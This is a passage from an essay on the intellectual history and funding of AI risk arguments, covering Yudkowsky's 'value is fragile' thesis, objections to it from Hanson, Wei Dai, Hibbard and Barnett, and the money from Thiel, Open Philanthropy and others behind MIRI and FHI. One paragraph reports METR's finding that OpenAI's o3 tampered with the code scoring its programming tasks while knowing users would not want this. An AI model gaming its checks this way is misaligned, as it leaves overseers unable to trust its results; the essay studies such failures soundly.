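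Wiener also thought that a perfect mechanical servant was a contradiction, since complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible. Yudkowsky's safe genie avoids the problem because it already wants what its owner wants, so it doesn't need to obey.

It is unclear whether Yudkowsky knew Wiener's article when he wrote about the Outcome Pump. In July 2013, a LessWrong post about the article linked to his Outcome Pump essay. He had already used a genie as an example in his 2004 essay on coherent extrapolated volition, when he lived in Georgia, so this part of his argument predates his move to California.

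### Every value except boredom

Yudkowsky published "Value is Fragile" on 29 January 2009, and Read the Sequences now reproduces it. The essay's main example is a future that keeps everything we value except boredom. The chess machine that makes everyone play the same game forever is based on this example.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind would not necessarily get bored, even though trying new things is useful. He draws on a problem from AI research, the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. A mind that values novelty only as a means will explore for a while and then stop.

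An invented example shows how soon. Suppose a mind has a million moments to fill. Each new experience is worth anything from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and is worth the same every time the mind repeats it. If the mind tries *n* experiences and then repeats the best one, the best will be worth 100*n*/(*n* + 1) on average, and the expected total is

50*n* + (1,000,000 − *n*) × 100*n*/(*n* + 1)

The total is highest when *n* is about 1,400. The mind would therefore spend 0.14% of its time on new experiences and the rest on a single old one. With 100 million moments, it would try about 14,000 experiences, only 0.014% of the time, so a longer future would make its life more monotonous.

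Some LessWrong readers rejected this. In the comments on *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, one argues that merely useful boredom needn't lead to a dull future, since a mind spreading through the galaxy would have new things to try for a very long time. The objection is good where the possibilities keep changing or are unlimited, but the calculation above assumes neither. And a mind like that would explore to build better spacecraft, say, and could still make the passengers live the same afternoon over and over.

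Yudkowsky gives two further examples. One is a mind that values the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or has a lover or friend. The other is a mind that makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. He admits he doesn't know whether the second is possible.

Eleven days earlier, in *In Praise of Boredom*, he had named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would be worst. He added that if aliens had evolved just these few, we might want to be friends with them. This makes the claim that value is fragile narrower than its slogan. If three qualities are enough for friendship, a future could lose many other human values, perhaps including humour and music, and still be worth something to us.

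### Whose future it would be

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought it narrow-minded to insist on human values, since beings very different from us might find great value in goals of their own. Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures, and that the future will look like this if things go right. But only some humans want such a future. A machine that maximises paperclips doesn't, so it won't create one. In his view, people who expect something wonderful to appear after human values have gone are relying on those values without noticing it.

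Robin Hanson, the economist who had started the blog, commented that he had read and considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this conclusion. (LessWrong lists the comments under *What is human morals and metamorals?*) He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that we judge evolution's path by the values it gave us, so the path is bound to look lucky.

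That answers Hanson's puzzle, but it also limits the argument. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser could regard a universe without paperclips as a total loss. Fragility therefore measures the loss to us and to minds like ours, which is reason enough for most people to want to prevent it.

Hanson's question also bears on how common values like ours might be elsewhere. A comment very probably written by Yudkowsky gives an evolved alien species, as a rough estimate, a high chance of having something like pleasure and pain, a medium chance of humanlike boredom, and a low chance of a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximiser that people programmed badly, the estimates are medium, low and low. Another reader complained that the estimates came without supporting arguments.

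A different commenter thought the essay was too optimistic about people, because human moralities differ and a machine that faithfully preserved human values might still create a future that some humans would find horrifying. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, by the Oxford research group Forethought, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of a mostly great future if people with power would come to understand what is truly valuable and want to pursue it. If they wouldn't, a machine that faithfully adopted its owner's values could still ruin the future.

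### When a small mistake costs little

The first main objection is that small errors in a machine's values might do little damage. Whether this is right depends on how the parts of value combine and what kind of error the machine makes.

Suppose that a good future needs both happiness and knowledge, and that a machine divides the available resources between them in shares *x* and *y*, which add up to 1. Let the true value of the future be √(*xy*), which is zero if either part is missing. An equal split is best, and is worth 0.5. A machine with a slightly wrong goal, *x*^0.6 × *y*^0.4, would put 60% into happiness and 40% into knowledge, producing a future worth 0.49, a loss of only 2%. A machine whose goal left out knowledge would put everything into happiness, producing a future worth nothing.

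But even a small error can be fatal if the machine's goal has no diminishing returns. A machine that maximises 0.51*x* + 0.49*y*, where *x* is happiness, puts all its resources into happiness because each unit counts for slightly more, and the true value is again zero. So the critics are right about some errors and wrong about others. Yudkowsky claimed only that some errors are fatal.

It remains unclear which kind of error a learning system would make. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has compared values with faces. A face with everything right except the nose looks terrible, and nobody could write down all the rules for a good face, but image generators learned to draw convincing ones from examples. This is encouraging about whether machines can learn complicated things, but less reassuring about a powerful optimiser, because an image generator produces typical faces and doesn't search for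 the most extreme picture that still counts as a face.

A second difficulty is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* contrasts values with truth-finding. A system that learns to get the right answers on many different problems should start getting them on others too, much as humans could work out general relativity although their ancestors never faced such a problem. Values may have no common core that generalises in this way, so a machine that behaves well on three problems may do the wrong thing on a very different fourth.

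The claim that values have no simple core has support from philosophy outside these circles, but it is open to dispute. LessWrong cites a long list by the American philosopher William Frankena of things that people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. Yudkowsky's conference paper cites Frankena's textbook *Ethics* (1973). A utilitarian would reply that people want most of these things because they make life happier, so only happiness is valued for its own sake. Yudkowsky usually tests this by asking whether someone would accept the happiness alone, for instance the feeling of having a friend without the friend. Many people say no, but that is evidence about what people want, and a utilitarian can answer that they are mistaken.

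The computer engineer Wei Dai, a regular on LessWrong, challenged the argument in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. He argues that even an AI that inherits all our complex values could produce a simple future. He imagines an alien who has every human value plus a far stronger wish to fill the universe with matter in a state of pure pleasure. The alien lives like a normal person as long as he can't fulfill that wish, but a superintelligence that adopted his values would make the universe very monotonous without making any mistake. People might have a similar hidden preference, so keeping every human value may be necessary for an interesting future but not enough to ensure one.

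### Machines that learn from people

The other main objection is that nobody has to write human values down, because machines can learn them. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and take it as their goal. Yudkowsky said that such a machine would end like his smile-seeking AI of 2004, by filling the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (August 2008) quotes Hibbard's indignant reply that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures of smiles would certainly not fool it.

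Yudkowsky answered that examples don't determine what a machine learns from them. Many different rules would classify every training photograph the same way but give different results for things nobody has photographed, such as a smile made of molecules. A machine that later becomes powerful enough to make such things will act on whichever rule it has learned. By then it may understand what its programmers meant but have no reason to act on it.

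Language models have made Hibbard's side of the argument much stronger. When MinibearRex reposted the essay on wishes in 2011, a reader suggested teaching the AI psychology before asking it for anything. Companies now do something close to this by training models on huge amounts of human writing. If someone asks such a model how to get their mother out of a burning building, it will advise calling the fire brigade and won't suggest blowing up the gas main.

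The researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong in October 2023 that GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year, could judge whether an outcome was good about as sensibly as most people. He concluded that engineers could use a model as a working description of human values, and said that MIRI had expected producing such a description to be one of the hard parts of AI alignment.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his 2007 essay, saying people were misrepresenting it as a claim that superintelligences would struggle to understand or predict human values. He wrote that the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". The essay was about how complex human values are, which matters because people have to get a machine to want what humans value, whatever it understands. Barnett had already said he wasn't accusing MIRI of the mistake Yudkowsky described. His point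 was about whether people could obtain a usable description of human values.

Yudkowsky is right about what his essay says, but Barnett's point weakens the larger argument. If a model already contains a good description of human values, engineers don't have to supply one, however long it is. They only have to get the model to act on that description, and an instruction to do that could be short. In 2011 Yudkowsky himself recommended that machines learn human values in detail.

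The dispute in 2025 and 2026 is therefore mostly about motivation, and about whether a learned description would remain reliable if a much more capable system searched for whatever scored highest on it. Some evidence supports Yudkowsky. METR, a group that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the code that scored it, and that the model acknowledged, when asked, that users wouldn't have wanted this. But models do what people mean far more often than the story of the Outcome Pump would suggest, and their makers have so far corrected many of the failures. Neither observation shows what would happen with a machine too powerful to correct. A LessWrong post of January 2025 asked whether the problem of hidden complexity was solved, and posts there still linked to the essay in May 2026.

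### Oxford, then Mountain View

Yudkowsky eventually took the argument to an academic conference with *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), which answers two common reactions to the problem of building a safe superintelligence. Some people propose a simple design they think is enough, and others say that constraining our creations is undesirable or unnecessary. Yudkowsky argues that the problem is solvable, but not simply.

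"Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI" gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's address as the Singularity Institute in San Francisco. The paper appeared at AGI-11, a conference Google hosted in Mountain View on 3–6 August 2011. Of the four arguments, value fragility is the only one whose main academic version has both an author and a conference in the Bay Area.

But a LessWrong commenter recalls that Yudkowsky had already presented the paper at the Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford that January. A programme from the Future of Humanity Institute (2011) supports this, listing a talk by him at Jesus College on 16 January called "Friendly AI: Why It's Not That Simple". Bostrom spoke the same afternoon, and so did Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then a neuroscientist at University College London.

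Springer in Germany published the conference volume, edited by Schmidhuber in Lugano, Kristinn Thórisson in Reykjavik and Moshe Looks at Google. Referees accepted 28 full papers and 26 short ones out of 103 submissions, according to the entry for Dewey (2011), *Learning what to value*, another paper in the volume. That is a little over half, so the conference was not very selective, but it gave the argument outside review more than three years after the essay on wishes. The printed paper is only six pages long, and most of the reasoning remained in a longer paper on the institute's website and in the blog posts.

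### Where a blog post comes from

Yudkowsky lived in the Bay Area when he wrote both essays, and his employer was there too, but the blog had ties to Virginia and Oxford. Hanson, who started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, taught economics at George Mason University in Virginia, and the blog named Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as its sponsor. The sponsorship may have meant little more than the use of the institute's name, but *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) describes Hanson as a research associate there.

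LessWrong opened a few weeks after "Value is Fragile" appeared, and Yudkowsky's old posts moved there. Trike Apps, a software firm in Melbourne, Australia, built and hosted the site using code that Reddit, then based in San Francisco, had made public. Both essays now have LessWrong addresses, and people often cite them as LessWrong posts, though the site didn't exist when Yudkowsky wrote them. The San Francisco imprint on MIRI's reissues is a similar anachronism.

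The readers lived in many countries, though mostly English-speaking ones. More than 1,600 people answered LessWrong's 2013 user survey, and a little over half of them lived in the United States. Britain came next, followed by Canada, Australia and Germany. The survey is weak evidence about who read the essays when they were new, because it reached only volunteers and took place more than four years after "Value is Fragile".

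"Placeless" is therefore a poor description of these essays. Anyone with an internet connection could read them and argue with them, but each part of the process happened in a particular place, and the places differed. The word fits the audience best and Yudkowsky worst, since he lived and worked in one region and could meet people there who shared his interests. His home is the best evidence that Bay Area culture shaped the argument. The main evidence against this is that he had been working on the same problem in Georgia, and that the blog's founder, in Virginia, read every step and disagreed. The surveys don't show how many of the American readers lived near Yudkowsky, because they count readers by country.

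## Who paid for the arguments and spread them

Yudkowsky wrote his essays on value fragility while the Singularity Institute employed him, so the institute's donors helped pay for them. The best-known donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who was then investing in technology companies from San Francisco. His first recorded support came ten months after the institute moved to the Bay Area, when he offered to match other people's donations up to $100,000 between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006. According to Timelines, donors gave enough to claim the whole sum. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors before the appeal closed.

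The institute launched a bigger appeal in May 2007, which Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described as a $400,000 challenge backed by Thiel. He put up half, according to *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on the longevity site Live Forever Club. The profile lists his foundation's total as more than $1,627,000 but gives no date. According to Timelines, he gave until 2015, so the average was about $160,000 a year, enough for one or two salaries.

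AI was only one of Thiel's interests. In December 2010 he held an evening for wealthy people from Silicon Valley, according to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes*. His foundation offered to match each guest's gifts to eight organisations, up to $1,000 per organisation. The reporter guessed that 200 people came, so the offer could have cost Thiel at most about $1.6 million. The eight included the Singularity Institute, the Seasteading Institute, which wants to build self-governing communities at sea, and the SENS Foundation, which works on reversing ageing. This fits very well with the mixture Barbrook and Cameron described, but it is evidence only about who was paying in 2010.

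### The Singularity Summit

The institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford on 13 May 2006, with Kurzweil's help, and held another every year through 2012. Five of the seven summits were in the Bay Area, including three in San Francisco and one in San Jose, and the other two were in New York.

Joshua Fox, who had written a reply to Waser with Shulman, thought the Summit was a distraction. In *The Singularity Wars* he calls it the institute's main publicity tool. Famous speakers made the institute look serious, but they talked about whatever new technology interested them. Even the institute's own speakers often strayed from the intelligence explosion.

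The Summit still influenced the people who came. Omohundro gave his earliest recorded talk on AI drives there in 2007. Timelines quotes a claim that the Summit had "a key causal role" in getting Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interested. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014.

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit and the "Singularity" name to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school that Kurzweil had helped start. The institute renamed itself MIRI the next month. Kurzweil had been listed as a board member of the institute for several years, but a commenter under Fox's article who had looked at the minutes concluded that, because of a misunderstanding, he didn't know he was a member for most of that time. Lists of advisors and speakers may therefore be misleading evidence of influence.

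### Tallinn, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy

From 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans matched donations to the institute up to $125,000. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has named MIRI as a key source of his views on AI risk. Evans found the institute through its writings about AI, according to the same commenter. Several of the institute's larger donors first heard of it from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010.

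GiveWell, a charity evaluator then based in New York, was harder to persuade. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky talked to the institute's staff in February 2011 and corresponded with Tallinn that spring. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was on their first call. On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute.

One of his objections was that the institute had neglected "tool" AI, a program that works out the best plan and shows it to people without carrying it out. A chess program that only suggests moves has no reason to stop people from switching it off, so he was questioning Omohundro's assumption that the machine acts in the world. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out plans, which suggests the institute was right to expect people to build them.

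Four years later Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, despite "strong reservations" about the technical research it had reviewed. It added $3.75 million in October 2017, $2.1 million in February 2019 and $7.7 million in February 2020. Ben Delo, a British cryptocurrency entrepreneur, supplied $1.46 million of the last grant. According to the EA Forum, its grants to MIRI totaled over $14.7 million by July 2022, about nine times what Thiel gave.

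Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the 2017 grant. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of "Logical Induction", a MIRI paper about how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved. Open Philanthropy had also funded enough other groups by then that a grant to MIRI would look less like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

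MIRI had changed too. In April 2013, eleven months after Karnofsky's post, it announced that it would do less publicity and more mathematics. His criticism may have contributed to the change, but the institute had started to reorganise under Luke Muehlhauser in 2011. Muehlhauser left for a job at Open Philanthropy in May 2015, fifteen months before Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI. His move is a good example of what Silva and Oduro describe as a community with overlapping funding networks.

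MIRI's biggest recorded gift came from an anonymous donor, not from Thiel or Open Philanthropy. In May 2021 the donor gave it $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, on condition that it spend no more than $2.5 million a year until 2024. Vitalik Buterin, who grew up in Canada and invented the cryptocurrency Ether, gave $4.4 million at about the same time.

### Musk, Martin and the Oxford institute

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to FLI for research on making AI beneficial. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* calls a donation from Musk, almost certainly this one, the first major funding for work on AI safety. Musk had publicly praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out six months before the donation.

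The money moved between regions several times. Tegmark, who was in Massachusetts, had become interested in the subject through a conference held mostly in the Bay Area. His Future of Life Institute took money from Musk, who lived in Los Angeles, and its first round of grants included $1.8 million for researchers at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

Until then a single benefactor had paid for most of the Oxford institute's work. James Martin, an English computing entrepreneur who lived in Bermuda, gave the university over £70 million in 2005, its largest gift at the time. Bostrom heard that Martin wanted to support research on the future and put his case to the university's fundraisers. Ough also reports a staff story that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a donor dinner. Bostrom's institute, FHI, was founded with a small part of the gift.

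According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), FHI received £1.3 million from Martin between 2006 and 2012, and £1.2 million more from the school he had endowed between 2012 and 2014. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, and private donors gave £760,000 before 2016. These sums total about £4.2 million over eleven years, 60% of it from Martin and his school. Martin's money was therefore the institute's main source of funding when Bostrom published his paper on orthogonality and finished *Superintelligence*.

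Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was more than three times what FHI had raised in its first eleven years. According to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*, Open Philanthropy had given FHI over $20 million by July 2022. This was more than it had given MIRI.

### Taking the donor's address for the birthplace

In 2018, the best-known AI risk institutes in Berkeley and Oxford both relied heavily on one San Francisco grant-maker, which could easily have given the impression that the arguments came from San Francisco too.

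Most of the arguments predate the donations, so the donors cannot have paid for their formulation. Good gave his lecture at IBM 47 years before Thiel's first matching appeal. Yudkowsky published his pages on convergent subgoals in June 2001, four and a half years before that appeal. Bostrom described a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal in 2003 and named the orthogonality thesis in 2012, and Open Philanthropy made its first grant to FHI in 2017. Musk's gift came after all four arguments were in print.

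Value fragility is harder to separate from Bay Area money. Yudkowsky's essay about wishes appeared in November 2007, six months after Thiel's second appeal. The money may well have made the essays possible, because Yudkowsky needed a salary while he wrote hundreds of blog posts. But he was already working on the problem in 2004, before Thiel's first recorded donation to the institute, so the money probably gave him time to develop an idea he already had.

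Instrumental convergence is also a mixed case. Thiel was supporting the institute when Omohundro spoke at its Summit, and the Summit helps explain who heard his argument. But Omohundro had his own company, so the Summit doesn't explain why he made it.

### What a university address doesn't show

Bostrom's position at Oxford does not mean that money had no effect on which ideas spread. FHI's history shows how much a funder could affect what its researchers studied.

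In its first years FHI mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union was paying for a project on it from 2006 to 2008. FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg quotes an explanation on LessWrong that, without enough private money, the institute had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work. In return for Amlin's money, FHI had to study whether insurers were creating a shared danger by all using the same models of catastrophes, though Ough writes that Sandberg found the subject fascinating.

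After 2015, and especially after Open Philanthropy's unrestricted grants, FHI could choose its own subjects. It grew to about 40 staff, and its AI governance team became its largest. It also started a two-year programme for young researchers and paid for doctoral students. Bostrom had made his arguments without this money, but it greatly increased the number of people paid to work on them.

Good's case suggests the same thing. His 1965 paper also had an Oxford address, but academics mostly neglected it, as Chalmers complained. The argument became widely known only after the institutes in California and Oxford took it up. Money can't be the whole explanation, since by then computers had also become far more powerful and the idea seemed less fanciful.

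Universities can also limit what donors' money achieves. In late 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring, so a large part of the £13.3 million went unspent. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received. The university closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

Testing whether money decides which arguments spread would require comparing funded arguments with unfunded ones of similar quality. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) offers a possible comparison. Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, complained that the literature treated superintelligence as a technical problem when it was also a political one. He asked what would happen if programmers solved the technical problem completely and superintelligent machines served firms in an unregulated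 market.

His argument starts from the earnings that firms keep, *RE*:

*RE* = *F* − *wL* − (*i* + *δ*)*K* − *g*

Here *F* is the value of what firms produce, *wL* is wages, *iK* is payments to the owners of capital, *δK* is wear on equipment and *g* is taxes. Pueyo assumes that firms grow out of the earnings they keep, so competition favours those that cut the other four terms. As an invented example, if two firms start equal and one reinvests enough to grow 10% a year while the other grows 5%, the first is about ten times as large after 50 years.

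Wages would fall to what workers need to stay alive and working, or to nothing if machines replaced them. Dividends would fall to zero too, because a firm that paid its owners would lose to one that didn't. The rich would be no safer than anyone else, and all this could happen without any machine disobeying anyone.

Pueyo's thought experiment assumes that governments do nothing to stop this. It also seems to dismiss dividends too quickly, since owners who still control a firm can insist on being paid. But Bostrom's argument has disputed premises as well. Like Bostrom, Pueyo had a university post and published in a peer-reviewed journal, yet his argument isn't part of the five-step case that Swoboda and colleagues describe. That may be because no wealthy donor wanted to pay for research into the dangers of free markets, or because readers found his argument less convincing. One example isn't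 enough to tell which explanation is right.

### How the ideas travel now

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how the field passes on its ideas, looking at online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of First Monday that also included Gebru and Torres's paper. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computing student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job at a technology company to reduce the risks of AI. Later the student notices that the same community is shaping how companies, journalists and politicians think about AI.

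Ahmed and colleagues call this an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) raises two concerns based on their work. One is that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, so they may all come to think alike. The other is that a fairly small group has a large influence on policy. Neither concern depends on where the ideas began, since a student in Berlin or Bangalore could follow the same path without visiting California.

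The editors of the special issue, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, have a similar worry about universities and companies in general. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes their view that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish in the field's mainstream journals and conferences. If they are right, peer review protects less against donors' preferences than it appears to.

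The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 was a rough test of how much the community depends on any one donor. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed large sums to these causes that year through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when FTX went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues found that the community was "still going strong", so it didn't depend on Bankman-Fried, though it still had funding from Open Philanthropy.

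In March 2023 Open Philanthropy also offered prizes for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports 135 entries and a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute. The contest counts against the idea that the money simply buys agreement, although Open Philanthropy still chose which challenges to reward.

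*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. One reader thought the analysis had missed dozens of organisations. Silva and Oduro's percentages imply that the ten conferences they studied accepted about 35 safety papers in 2020 and about 1,300 in 2025. These papers show that a good deal of the field's work now goes through ordinary peer review, although Transformer's 2026 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also calls the field insular.

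These figures measure size but not location. San Francisco money was still going abroad in 2025. In May and June of that year, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $3.8 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain. The centre began as FHI's governance team and left the university in 2021.

By 2026 some of the people making the arguments worked for the companies building the systems. In July, staff at AI companies issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Hinton and Bengio published a paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Hinton and Bengio built their careers in Toronto and Montreal, but OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. The Bay Area is therefore much more important to the arguments now than it was when Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom first made them. Critics who say that the arguments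 serve Silicon Valley can point out that these employees have a stake in their companies' reputations. But employees who warn about their own products may also be putting their own income and their companies' income at risk.
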